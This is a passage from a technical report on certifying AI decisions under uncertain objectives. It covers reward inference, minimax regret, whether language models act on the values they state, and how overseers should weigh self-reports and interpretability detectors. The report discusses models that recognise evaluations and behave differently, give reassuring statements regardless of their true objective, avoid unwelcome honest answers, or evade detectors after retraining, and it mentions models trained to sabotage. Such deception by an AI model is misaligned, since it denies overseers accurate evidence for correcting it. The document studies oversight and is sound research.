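Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. When the questions concentrated on rewards that mattered to the current best policy or its strongest alternative, they reached a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the ranges, remained. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 unknown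 rewards. I think this is the most encouraging result for certifying decisions under uncertain objectives, because it means a decision can be settled while much of the objective is still uncertain. The method depends on having someone who can answer questions about the reward truthfully.

Oh and Kim note that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard. The usual shortcut, working backwards one step at a time, fails because it would let the worst-case reward change from step to step. Regan and Boutilier instead solve the problem for a few possible rewards, search for a reward that makes the resulting policy look worse, add it to the list and repeat. Their exact search was practical only for small problems, but a faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

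### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent should treat the reward its designer wrote down as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. This early work in value alignment used small grid worlds, but it is a clear example of using a prior over objectives.

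Their likelihood assumes that designers usually write rewards that work well in training:

probability of the written reward ∝ exp(β × true reward that it earns in the training environment)

The number β represents how good the designer is at writing the reward. If two candidate true rewards favour the same behaviour in training, the written reward provides little evidence for one over the other.

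In an example from "Inverse Reward Design", a designer trains a robot on maps of grass and dirt and forgets that lava exists, so the written reward gives lava no penalty. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the posterior for that weight is as wide as the prior. The robot samples possible rewards from the posterior and picks the route with the best worst-case total. It avoids lava on test maps that contain it, while a robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through it. In a harder version, the robot has no direct indicator for lava and sees only 50 numerical measurements of each square. The cautious robot still does better than the literal one, but both do much worse when a classifier first sorts the squares into grass, dirt and target, because the classifier sometimes mistakes lava for the target.

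Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this kind of caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They also found that the worst case depends on where each reward's zero is set. If every candidate reward is shifted so that action 2 is worth zero, the agent chooses action 2 unless action 1 is better under every sampled reward. A different shift could reverse the choice, even though adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which actions it favours. The team tried several reference points and got the best results by setting the value of the average behaviour in training to zero.

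Certificates and minimax regret don't have this problem. Both compare actions under the same reward function, so a constant added to every action's reward cancels. Maximin with action 2's reward set to zero is the test for certifying action 1 against action 2, applied to each sampled reward function separately.

Ratner and colleagues later used a similar likelihood to make rewards easier to write. Designers wrote a separate reward for each training environment, and the program combined them into one posterior. In two user studies, this took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments, and the resulting plans had 70% less regret in new environments. They planned with the posterior mean, so the remaining uncertainty did not make the robot more cautious.

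### Different rewards, same behaviour

The lava weight stays uncertain however long the designer trains the robot on grass and dirt. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, has the same problem in general. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when unlimited data of the available kind could not determine it.

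*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward leave different kinds of data unchanged. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which doesn't change optimal behaviour. Another is potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves. A third is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same.

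The third change can be dangerous. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability in training. One candidate objective gives 1 to each outcome, and another gives 10 to A and −8 to B. Both make the action worth 1 on average, so a system behaves the same way under either objective. If A happens only 10% of the time after deployment, the action is still worth 1 under the first objective but −6.2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the probabilities of the next state change for some action, a reward that fits the training behaviour perfectly can give that action any average value in the new environment. Their result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action, as most real objectives presumably do.

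Ambiguity about the reward is harmless when it does not affect the decision. For example, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that someone who wants only an optimal policy can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. A certificate similarly requires only that the candidate rewards lead to the same decision. But when the data are consistent with several rewards that lead to different decisions, the choice depends on the prior. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) computes the average of all the rewards that fit a demonstrated behaviour. By the argument above, a risk-neutral agent needs only this average, but the average depends on the prior used to define it.

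An overseer can tell two objectives apart only in situations where they recommend different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse that should find cheese in a maze, where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. They prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough in training, a policy of always going to the corner can count as nearly optimal. They then let an adversary choose the mazes to maximise the mouse's regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary supplies the mazes that distinguish the two goals. In their experiments, fewer mice learned the wrong goal with this training, but some still did.

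The method assumes that developers can create the distinguishing situations and reward the right behaviour in them. Creating them may not be enough if the system can recognise a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that finite behavioural evidence may not uniquely identify a system's objective if the system behaves differently when evaluated.

### Inferring a language model's reward

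Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied Bayesian reward inference to language models. They took models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters and trained a copy of each to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tested whether they could recover that reward from the text alone.

The evidence consists of pairs. For each prompt in a public dataset of about 99,000, the trained copy and the original model each write a short continuation. A fixed encoder turns each text into a vector of features φ, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights θ. The prior on the weights is a Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance in every direction. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons:

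probability that the trained copy's text is preferred = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α θ·Δφ))

Here Δφ is the difference between the two feature vectors, and α is a fixed constant. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian in which the weights are independent. They process the data in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior.

| Result on the toxicity task | 1-billion-parameter Llama | 8-billion-parameter Llama |
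|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Chance that a non-toxic text scores above a toxic one | 83% | 92% |

On a second task, where the hidden reward measured helpfulness, the method ranked about 73% of pairs correctly with either model. The best evidence that the inferred reward was meaningful came from retraining the original model on it. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to produce non-toxic but useless fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it stayed fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true classifier.

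Bou and colleagues also report that the posterior shrank in every round, but this is weak evidence for their claim that the reward was becoming better identified. Under their model, every comparison reduces the fitted variances, whichever text was preferred, so pairs with randomly assigned labels would shrink the posterior too. They also find a far smaller posterior after five rounds than after a single round, with almost the same accuracy. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive at once or in batches, so if both runs used the same pairs, the difference must come from the approximation.

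The posterior's width is more useful as a warning about unfamiliar inputs. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated the texts with keywords from the clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity classifier's own output scored no higher than 0.58.

All of these results use one prior, so they cannot show how much the conclusions depend on it. If a feature never differed between the two texts in any pair, the data contain no information about its weight, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. Under the zero-mean Gaussian prior, the model is then equally likely to favour or avoid the feature. These even odds are an assumption, though they could be mistaken for a finding. If we allow prior means from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the model favours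 the feature ranges from 16% to 84%. When the data are 99 times as informative as the prior about a feature's weight, the same change moves the posterior mean by only about 0.01 in either direction.

An analysis over a set of priors would take a particular decision and look for the prior that is worst for it:

1. Choose a question, such as whether the inferred objective favours a specific harmful completion over a safe one.
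2. Declare a set of priors, for example all those within a density ratio of 3 of the Gaussian, together with a range of prior means for features that the data barely cover.
3. Compute the upper posterior probability of a yes.
4. Increase the size of the set until the decision changes, and report that size as the robustness radius.

For the density ratio part, step 3 is a single multiplication. If the base posterior gives the harmful preference a probability of 5%, the worst prior triples its odds, which raises the probability to about 14%. But the calculation needs an accurate base posterior. A Gaussian that treats correlated weights as independent often understates their uncertainty, and that error would carry over to the bound. The set also contains only rewards that are linear in the chosen features, a limitation that Bou and colleagues acknowledge.

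In their May 2026 research agenda, *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues suggest that auditors describe the whole set of reward functions consistent with a model's behaviour and use it to bound the probability of harmful actions in untested conditions. Economists use this approach, called partial identification, to report the range of answers that data allow when the data don't determine a single one. For each reward function in the set, an auditor would predict what the model would do in the new conditions, then report the highest probability of harm across the set.

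Frauen and colleagues pose this as an open problem and give no algorithm or experiment. Results on non-identifiability suggest it will be hard. The zero reward is consistent with any behaviour and permits any action, so an auditor who leaves it in the set gets an upper bound of 1. The auditor also needs something other than behaviour in familiar conditions to connect the model's objective in those conditions to its objective in new ones.

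### Errors of scale

The file server example assumes that a finished task is worth 1 whatever r is, which makes the candidate rewards comparable. Rival objectives may have no shared unit, and one can't be inferred from behaviour, because multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy choices reveal the size of a reward if the amount of noise is known, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But in the Bradley–Terry formula, doubling α and halving every weight gives exactly the same probabilities, so the scale depends on the value chosen for α.

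An error of scale has the same effect on a choice as an error in the odds. Let p₁ and p₂ be the posterior probabilities of two objectives, and u₁(a) and u₂(a) the utilities they give to action a. We fix the zero point by giving some default action, such as withholding permission, a utility of 0 under both. If we multiply the stakes under the second objective by c, the expected utility of each action becomes

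p₁ u₁(a) + c p₂ u₂(a)

Suppose instead that we keep the stakes fixed and multiply the odds of the second objective by c. The new probabilities are p₁ and c p₂, each divided by p₁ + c p₂. Each action's expected utility is the expression above divided by that same positive number, so the actions keep the same order.

A robustness radius over priors therefore also measures how much error in the scale of the stakes a decision can tolerate. The overseer's radius was 9 after the reassuring statement, so acting remains at least as good as withholding even if a mismatched system would cause a loss of 900 instead of 100. The two kinds of error multiply, so if the prior odds are wrong by a factor of 3, the decision can tolerate only a threefold error in the stakes. With more than two objectives, a certificate over a density ratio class with constant k also covers every rescaling in which no objective's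 stakes grow more than k times relative to another's.

If c has no known limit, the allowance has to be infinite. An action can then be certified only if it is at least as good as the alternatives under every objective taken separately. Probabilities help only if they rule out an objective entirely.

One common response is to rescale each objective so that its best and worst options are one unit apart, but this only hides the choice of c. Suppose r is −3 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. On the original scale, the careful policy has an expected value of 7 and the fast policy 6. The values of the three policies span 27 units if r is −3 and 13 if r is 2, and after dividing by those spans, the fast policy scores higher. If we drop the clean-up policy, which neither calculation ranked first, the spans become 9 and 11 and the careful policy scores higher again. An analyst who has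 to normalise would do better to pick one scale, explain it, and report how far it could be wrong before the decision changed.

### Objectives that leave some options unranked

All of this assumes that each candidate objective ranks every pair of outcomes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have objectives of that kind. The argument starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, which concerns how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people at different levels of welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations satisfies every one of a set of conditions that most people find compelling. One condition is that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is happier. Together, the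 conditions produce a cycle in which each outcome must be at least as good as the next, and the last at least as good as the first.

Eckersley's alternative is a partial order, in which some pairs of outcomes are incomparable. Breaking a cycle this way requires leaving at least two of its comparisons open, because if only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity. Eckersley also considers a probability distribution over complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition in the cycle, so in a cycle of n conditions, at least one is violated with probability 1/n or more. For four conditions, that bound is 25%.

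Certificates define a partial order over actions. One action ranks above another if it is at least as good under every prior in the set and better under at least one, so many pairs will have no ranking. Eckersley's suggestions for such pairs include doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random and looking harder for a clearly better option. Eckersley acknowledges that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is itself an action, and its consequences may need ranking too.

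Another of Eckersley's rules is to take the action most likely to be best if its probability of being best exceeds the runner-up's by a required margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. This rule uses only rankings, so it avoids the scale problem but doesn't account for how much is at stake. Before the system made its statement, the overseer thought there was a 90% chance that acting was better than withholding. The rule would have recommended acting for any required margin up to 80 percentage points, even though the possible loss was ten times the possible gain and the expected utility of acting was −1.

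Eckersley's argument also raises doubt about whether a set of priors can cover the correct objective. An overseer who declares such a set usually assumes that one objective is correct and hopes that the set allows for it. If the impossibility theorems mean that no complete ranking is correct, no set of complete rankings can contain a correct one. A certificate would still show that every ranking in the set supports the action, which is a reasonable standard when people disagree about ethics, but it would no longer be a claim about the correct objective.

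## What an AI system's stated values reveal about its decisions

An overseer can ask an AI system what it values. The worked example assumed that a system with a mismatched objective (H2) produces the reassuring statement only a tenth as often as one with a matching objective (H1), so the statement multiplied the odds of a match by 10. Researchers have run many experiments on whether language models act on the values they profess, but those experiments mostly measure how well words and choices agree, not this ratio. A model can score well on agreement even if its reassurances provide no evidence that its objective matches.

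### How much a statement should count

It is tempting to give a system's own account of its values a fixed weight, like one vote on a committee. Bayes' rule has no place for such a weight, because the likelihood ratio already does that job. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

With two hypotheses, the statement shifts the log-odds of every prior in the set by the same amount. The shifts look uneven only when we convert the odds back into probabilities.

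| Prior on H1 | Posterior if the ratio is 10 | Posterior if the ratio is 2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| 0.81 | 0.977 | 0.909 |
| 0.91 | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

Acting is certified over the contamination class with ε = 0.1 only if the statement's likelihood ratio exceeds about 2.35. The lowest prior on H1 in that class is 0.81, or odds of 4.26 to 1, and acting requires odds of 10 to 1, so the threshold is 10/4.26. If matched systems always produce the statement, mismatched ones must produce it less than 43% of the time. The density ratio class requires a likelihood ratio of 3.3 with k = 3 and 10 with k = 9.

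There are good reasons to expect the real ratio to be much closer to 1. A developer who trains a model to describe its published values rewards the description directly, and a system can learn to give that description whatever its actual objective turns out to be. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, a 2026 benchmark of how AI agents treat animal welfare, cites two relevant results. Tice and colleagues added documents that discussed alignment in a particular way to a model's training text, and the resulting models reliably adopted the documents' position. Kutasov and colleagues found that standard chat-based training did not reliably carry over to other settings, whereas fine-tuning on synthetic documents aligned a model's behaviour both in chat and when it acted as an agent. Training that works only in chat can produce systems that give the right answer and then do something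 else, and such systems bring the ratio down.

Suppose 99% of matched systems and 98% of mismatched ones produce the reassuring statement. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.01. If the percentages were equal, the statement should not change any prior in the set, however detailed or sincere it sounded.

Asking a system about its values can still be worthwhile, because an alarming answer may be informative even when a reassuring one isn't. With the same percentages, 1% of matched systems and 2% of mismatched ones give an alarming answer, so an alarming answer halves the odds on H1. An overseer with a prior of 0.95 on H1, or odds of 19, would let the system act after a reassuring answer but not after an alarming one, which lowers the odds to 9.5.

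Asking the system again helps only if its answer could have been different. Nine independent answers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would multiply the odds by 2.36, just enough for the certificate. But a system that has learned one description of its values will probably repeat it. If it is certain to repeat its first answer, the other eight have a ratio of 1 and don't change the odds.

The developer's published specification is even weaker evidence. Its text is the same whatever objective the training produced, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. It does affect the prior, because a developer who trained a system towards a good specification is more likely to get a good objective than one who didn't.

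The analysis above assumes that the overseer knows the statement's probability under each hypothesis, but the overseer may not know how reliable the statement is.

### Whether models act on the values they profess

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to language models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wrote 23 general questions, paraphrased each one ten times, and recorded how often a model endorsed one of two competing principles. They then described specific situations and recorded how often the model's choice followed the same principle. The two frequencies differed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini, and GPT-4.1 completely reversed its preference on one question about risk.

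Some of these gaps are poor evidence of inconsistency. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, and a model can answer yes without having that preference. Another is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupational roles. In the matching test, the model must complete a sentence about a nurse with either "she" or "he", so even a model that is trying to avoid stereotypes has to pick one.

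In *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested how much the lack of a neutral answer matters. They studied 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, that earlier researchers had drawn from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published documents. They got each model's stated ranking by asking it to compare the values two at a time in the abstract, and its revealed ranking by having it choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

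When models had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models. It rose markedly when they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Forced answers had apparently been adding noise, since even the most decisive model gave neutral answers to 48% of these comparisons. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell close to zero or below for many of them, because too few firm choices remained for a reliable ranking.

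With 16 values, even a correlation of 0.7 means a value's two ranks typically differ by three or four places.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker relationship with different instruments. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, filled in a standard psychological questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. They then chose between actions in dilemmas based on Reddit posts, where each action expressed a different value. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 human participants. The human result suggests that much of the gap between stated values and choices comes from the instruments. The questionnaire asks how important a value is in general, but a dilemma about a career or an investment may give that value little chance to affect the choice.

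The values a model states also depend on how it is asked. Huang and colleagues found that rewording the prompts changed questionnaire scores considerably more than it changed choices in dilemmas. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared the values that five small open models expressed in short answers and in longer ones containing 5, 10 or 20 arguments. These values correlated only weakly between short and long answers, and between long answers of different lengths. An overseer who relies on a measured likelihood ratio should therefore ask exactly the question used to measure it.

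A system's explanation of a single decision might be more reliable than a general description of its values. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested this with choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option scored low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, and neither option was better on all of them. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, made hundreds of choices and named the attribute that had mattered most in each. Freedman and Toni fitted a simple statistical model to the choices in 400 problems of each type, then used it to predict the choice and the deciding attribute in 100 new ones.

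The fitted model predicted 80.4% of the choices, but the attribute that the language model named matched the inferred one only 61% of the time. The 61% figure probably understates the accuracy of the self-reports. When the fitted model predicts the wrong choice, its deciding attribute favours the option that the language model rejected, so a sensible explanation of the actual choice can't match it. This limits overall agreement to about 80%, and agreement could be as high as 76% among the choices that the fitted model predicted correctly. However, a random guess among the attributes that favoured the chosen option would match at least a third of the time. The self-reports were informative, but not reliable enough to trust any one of them on its own.

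All these experiments use imagined situations. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticise the earlier stated-versus-revealed study for this, and in August 2026 they published experiments in which 20 models had to carry out the task they chose. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time. A model with this tendency could claim to value honesty and give only honest answers, so neither asking about its values nor checking its answers would reveal the avoidance.

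Wang, Lobanova and colleagues also found preferences that an overseer would be unlikely to ask about, such as an aversion to work from the real estate sector. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a task in which a model's work led to a donation, and how many attempts the model made depended on who would receive the money. However, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

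These experiments all predate the models of late 2026. The most capable model that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested was GPT 5.4. In *Mind the Gap*, stated and revealed rankings agreed more closely in more capable models (a correlation of 0.58) when neutral answers were allowed in the stated part. That trend covers only 16 models and disappears when neutral answers are not allowed, so it is a weak basis for predicting how newer models behave.

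Sometimes it isn't clear what acting on the stated values would involve. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues gave models scenarios in which one value conflicted with another. According to Mahajan and colleagues, the tests exposed contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications, and strong disagreement between models predicted such problems well. If two reasonable readings of a specification lead to different actions, an overseer can't assign a single utility of +10 to "the objective matches the stated values". The overseer needs to use a separate hypothesis for each reading, or at least the lower of the two utilities.

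### Why a correlation is not a likelihood ratio

These experiments measure the correlation between a model's words and its own choices. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a high likelihood ratio, which compares how often matched and mismatched systems produce the same words.

Suppose a model's choices follow its stated ranking of 16 values exactly, except that the value it ranks first comes last in its choices. The rank correlation between the two orderings is still 0.65, close to what Llama 3.1 405B achieved. If the misplaced value is respect for human oversight, an overseer deciding whether to let the model act alone would care about little besides that error. The correlation weights all the values equally, but the overseer's loss may depend on just one.

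Unlike the likelihood ratio, the correlation also depends on how common matched systems are. Suppose half of matched systems and 5% of mismatched ones give a particular answer, so the likelihood ratio is 10. If half the systems in a population are matched, the correlation between giving the answer and being matched is 0.50. If 99% are matched, it falls to 0.09, although the answer is just as strong evidence about any one system.

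Existing experiments also lack a comparison group. The ten models that Huang and colleagues tested made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The models' objectives may be alike, in which case the sample doesn't include both matched and mismatched systems, or they may differ in ways that advice about Reddit dilemmas doesn't reveal. Either way, nobody can use these data to calculate how often a mismatched system gives a reassuring answer.

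Estimating the ratio would take a different experiment:

1. Train one group of models towards the published values, and another towards known objectives that conflict with those values on the task the overseer cares about.
2. Give both groups the same final training, including whatever teaches a model to describe its values.
3. Check how each model behaves on the task, to confirm that the final training left its group's objective in place.
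4. In new conversations, ask every model the question that the overseer would ask.
5. Divide the proportion of matched models that give the reassuring answer by the proportion of mismatched ones that do.

Without step 2, the mismatched models would not have been trained to give the reassuring answer, and the estimated ratio would be too high.

The sample has to consist of separately trained models, because asking one model fifty times only measures how consistent that model is. Suppose all 50 matched models and 10 of the 50 mismatched ones give the reassuring answer. The estimated ratio is 5, and exact binomial limits give 95% confidence that the true ratio is at least 2.7, which is enough for the certificate. With 20 models in each group and the same proportions, the lower limit is 1.9, which is not enough. Training a hundred frontier models wouldn't be feasible, but fine-tuning a hundred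 copies of one model might be. The copies would share most of their training, so the result would apply mainly to systems built from the same base model.

Developers already build models with known faults. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a test of whether the company's pre-release audits could catch models it had trained to sabotage it overtly. Such models could supply part of the mismatched group, but they may be much easier to detect than a system whose objective went wrong by accident, so a ratio measured on them alone could be too favourable. More varied mismatched models would help, although the experimenter can include only the kinds of mismatch people have thought of.

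### Putting the stated values in the prompt

An overseer could also put the stated values in the prompt and hope that the system follows them. Whether this works is a causal question, separate from whether the statement is evidence. Two mismatched systems might state the same values equally often, so that their statements have the same likelihood ratio, while only one of them changes its behaviour when the values appear in its prompt.

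Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of values as a system prompt (standing instructions), then repeated the dilemmas. A few small models, such as Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, moved modestly closer to their stated rankings. Many others moved further away, including every Claude model tested. In an earlier study by Liu and colleagues, similar prompts improved alignment by about 23% with three values but by only about 4% with six. A list of 16 values may be too much to apply to a dilemma that depends on two of them.

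Instructions to follow a single value work much better. Huang and colleagues asked four models to pick the action that best expressed a given value, and the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. When the prompt instead told them to act as a person who strongly held that value, they were less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, an average of 3.9%. Huang and colleagues interpret the decline as resistance to role-play. But picking at random among four options would be right only 25% of the time, so the instruction still had a very large effect on what the models chose.

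In the overseer's calculation, a causal effect belongs in the utilities, because it changes what happens if the system acts. Suppose the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, but putting the values in the prompt makes some fraction s of mismatched systems behave as well as matched ones. Under the worst prior in the contamination class, the expected utility of acting is

0.81 × 10 + 0.19 × [10s − 100(1 − s)] = 20.9s − 10.9

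Acting is certified if s is at least 0.52. The prompt would have to correct more than half of the mismatched systems without making any matched system worse, and the results for long lists of values give little reason to expect that.

An overseer who asks a model about its values and then assigns the task in the same conversation has both gathered evidence and altered the prompt, and these effects are easy to confuse in practice. Gu and colleagues recommend a new conversation for each question because a model that has stated a principle tends to give later answers consistent with it. A test of the whole procedure should still ask the questions first and assign the task in the same conversation. To test the likelihood ratio alone, the questions and the task should be in separate conversations.

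### Uncertainty that learning does not remove

Even if the overseer could learn the system's objective for certain, the result of letting it act would still be uncertain. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. In their model, a decision has a cost that depends on an unknown parameter and on a random outcome. For small errors, the worst-case expected cost is approximately

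expected cost + a × posterior sensitivity + b × likelihood sensitivity

where a and b grow with the size of the errors that the analyst allows in each part. For a broad class of distance measures, and leaving out a shared constant, the posterior sensitivity is the standard deviation of the expected cost across parameter values. The likelihood sensitivity is the standard deviation of the cost when the parameter is fixed, averaged over the posterior. As data accumulate and the posterior settles on one parameter value, the first falls to zero. The second generally doesn't.

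For the overseer, the parameter is the system's objective. Suppose a matched system completes the task 98% of the time, with a utility of 12, and makes a serious mistake 2% of the time, with a utility of −88. Its average utility is +10, as in the original example, and the standard deviation is 14. Suppose also that a mismatched system always causes the loss of 100.

| | Before the statement | After it, with a ratio of 10 | Once H1 is certain |
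|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of H1 | 0.9 | 0.989 | 1 |
| Posterior sensitivity | 33 | 11.5 | 0 |
| Likelihood sensitivity | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14 |

The statement removes about two thirds of the posterior sensitivity and slightly increases the likelihood sensitivity, because more of the weight is on the hypothesis with the uncertain outcome. Even an overseer who knows a system's values perfectly can't infer from them how often the system makes mistakes. The overseer also needs evidence about its competence, such as the failure records that software assessors use.

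Gotoh and colleagues use "likelihood" to mean the distribution of outcomes given the parameter, whereas in "likelihood ratio" it means the probability that a system with a certain objective makes a certain statement. An error in this probability corrupts the posterior itself, and neither sensitivity reliably reveals the error. Suppose the overseer treats three statements as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, but the true ratio is 1. The overseer's odds rise from 9 to 9,000 when they should have stayed at 9. The posterior sensitivity falls from 33 to about 1.2, so the decision looks very secure even though the overseer has learned nothing.

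### Evidence from inside the model

A system's internal activity might provide a better likelihood ratio than its words. Training usually rewards what a model outputs, so two systems that give the same answer may compute it differently. Interpretability researchers try to detect these differences by examining a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

The need for this evidence is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic explains that the company's interpretability team has moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks towards nearer-term safety work. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's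 reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also moved because investigations of misbehaviour often depend on knowing what a model was thinking when it acted.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in ordinary language, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information in the activation. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. In a separate test on a model deliberately trained to have a fault, automated auditors with access to the descriptions did better than those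 using baseline methods.

An overseer who detects that a model has recognised a test can discount its good behaviour on that test, but still doesn't know the model's objective. How often a method finds a deliberately planted fault bears more directly on the likelihood ratio, but the overseer also needs to know how often the same method flags a sound model.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of matched systems. It must then flag at least 60% of mismatched ones for the absence of a flag to have a likelihood ratio above 2.35. If it flags 80%, the ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Acting is then certified over the contamination class, with a worst-case expected utility of about 4.8, even if the system's own statement provides no evidence. So even a detector that misses a fifth of mismatched systems is more useful than a statement that every system has learned to make.

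However, the written descriptions can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so they check their case studies with independent methods. Lindsey considers it urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations.

Retraining a model until a detector stops raising alarms can also worsen the detector's likelihood ratio. The retraining may remove the bad objective, or only the signs that the detector recognises. In the second case, mismatched systems pass as often as matched ones, so a clean reading has a likelihood ratio of 1. A developer could guard against this by keeping at least one detector out of training and remeasuring its error rates on models with known objectives whenever the training method changes.

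## Harm bounds from the most cautious plausible hypothesis

The methods so far take the worst case over a set of priors. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) keeps a single prior and takes the worst case over plausible hypotheses instead. The aim is a guardrail, a check that runs before each action of an AI system and blocks the action if it is too likely to cause harm. The guardrail has a list of hypotheses about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. It judges the action by the highest of these probabilities among the plausible hypotheses.

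They explain the idea with a committee whose members' theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the others may outvote the correct member. If it instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true probability. Real hypotheses don't all fit the data equally well, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones it can safely ignore. All the results below assume that the true hypothesis is on the list with a prior above zero.

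### Independent data

Suppose the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and no two hypotheses make identical predictions about them. A 1949 theorem by J. L. Doob then implies that the posterior of the true hypothesis tends to 1, so after some number of observations it stays above the posterior of every rival.

From then on, the guardrail can multiply each hypothesis's posterior by its probability of harm and pick the hypothesis with the largest product. This product is at least as large as the product for the true hypothesis, and the chosen hypothesis's posterior is no higher than the true one's. The chosen hypothesis's probability of harm must therefore be at least as high as the true probability.

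The result does not give the number of observations required, so an overseer can't tell whether the guarantee has started to apply. Before it applies, the reported bound can be too low. If the true hypothesis has a posterior of 0.2 and gives a 50% chance of harm, while a rival has a posterior of 0.8 and gives 20%, multiplying each posterior by its chance of harm yields 0.10 and 0.16. The guardrail therefore picks the rival and reports 20%, although the true chance of harm is 50%.

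The conditions also fit AI objectives poorly. The objectives "collect the coin" and "reach the end" lead to almost the same predictions about training, and an agent that learns as it acts does not produce independent data.

### How far the true hypothesis can fall

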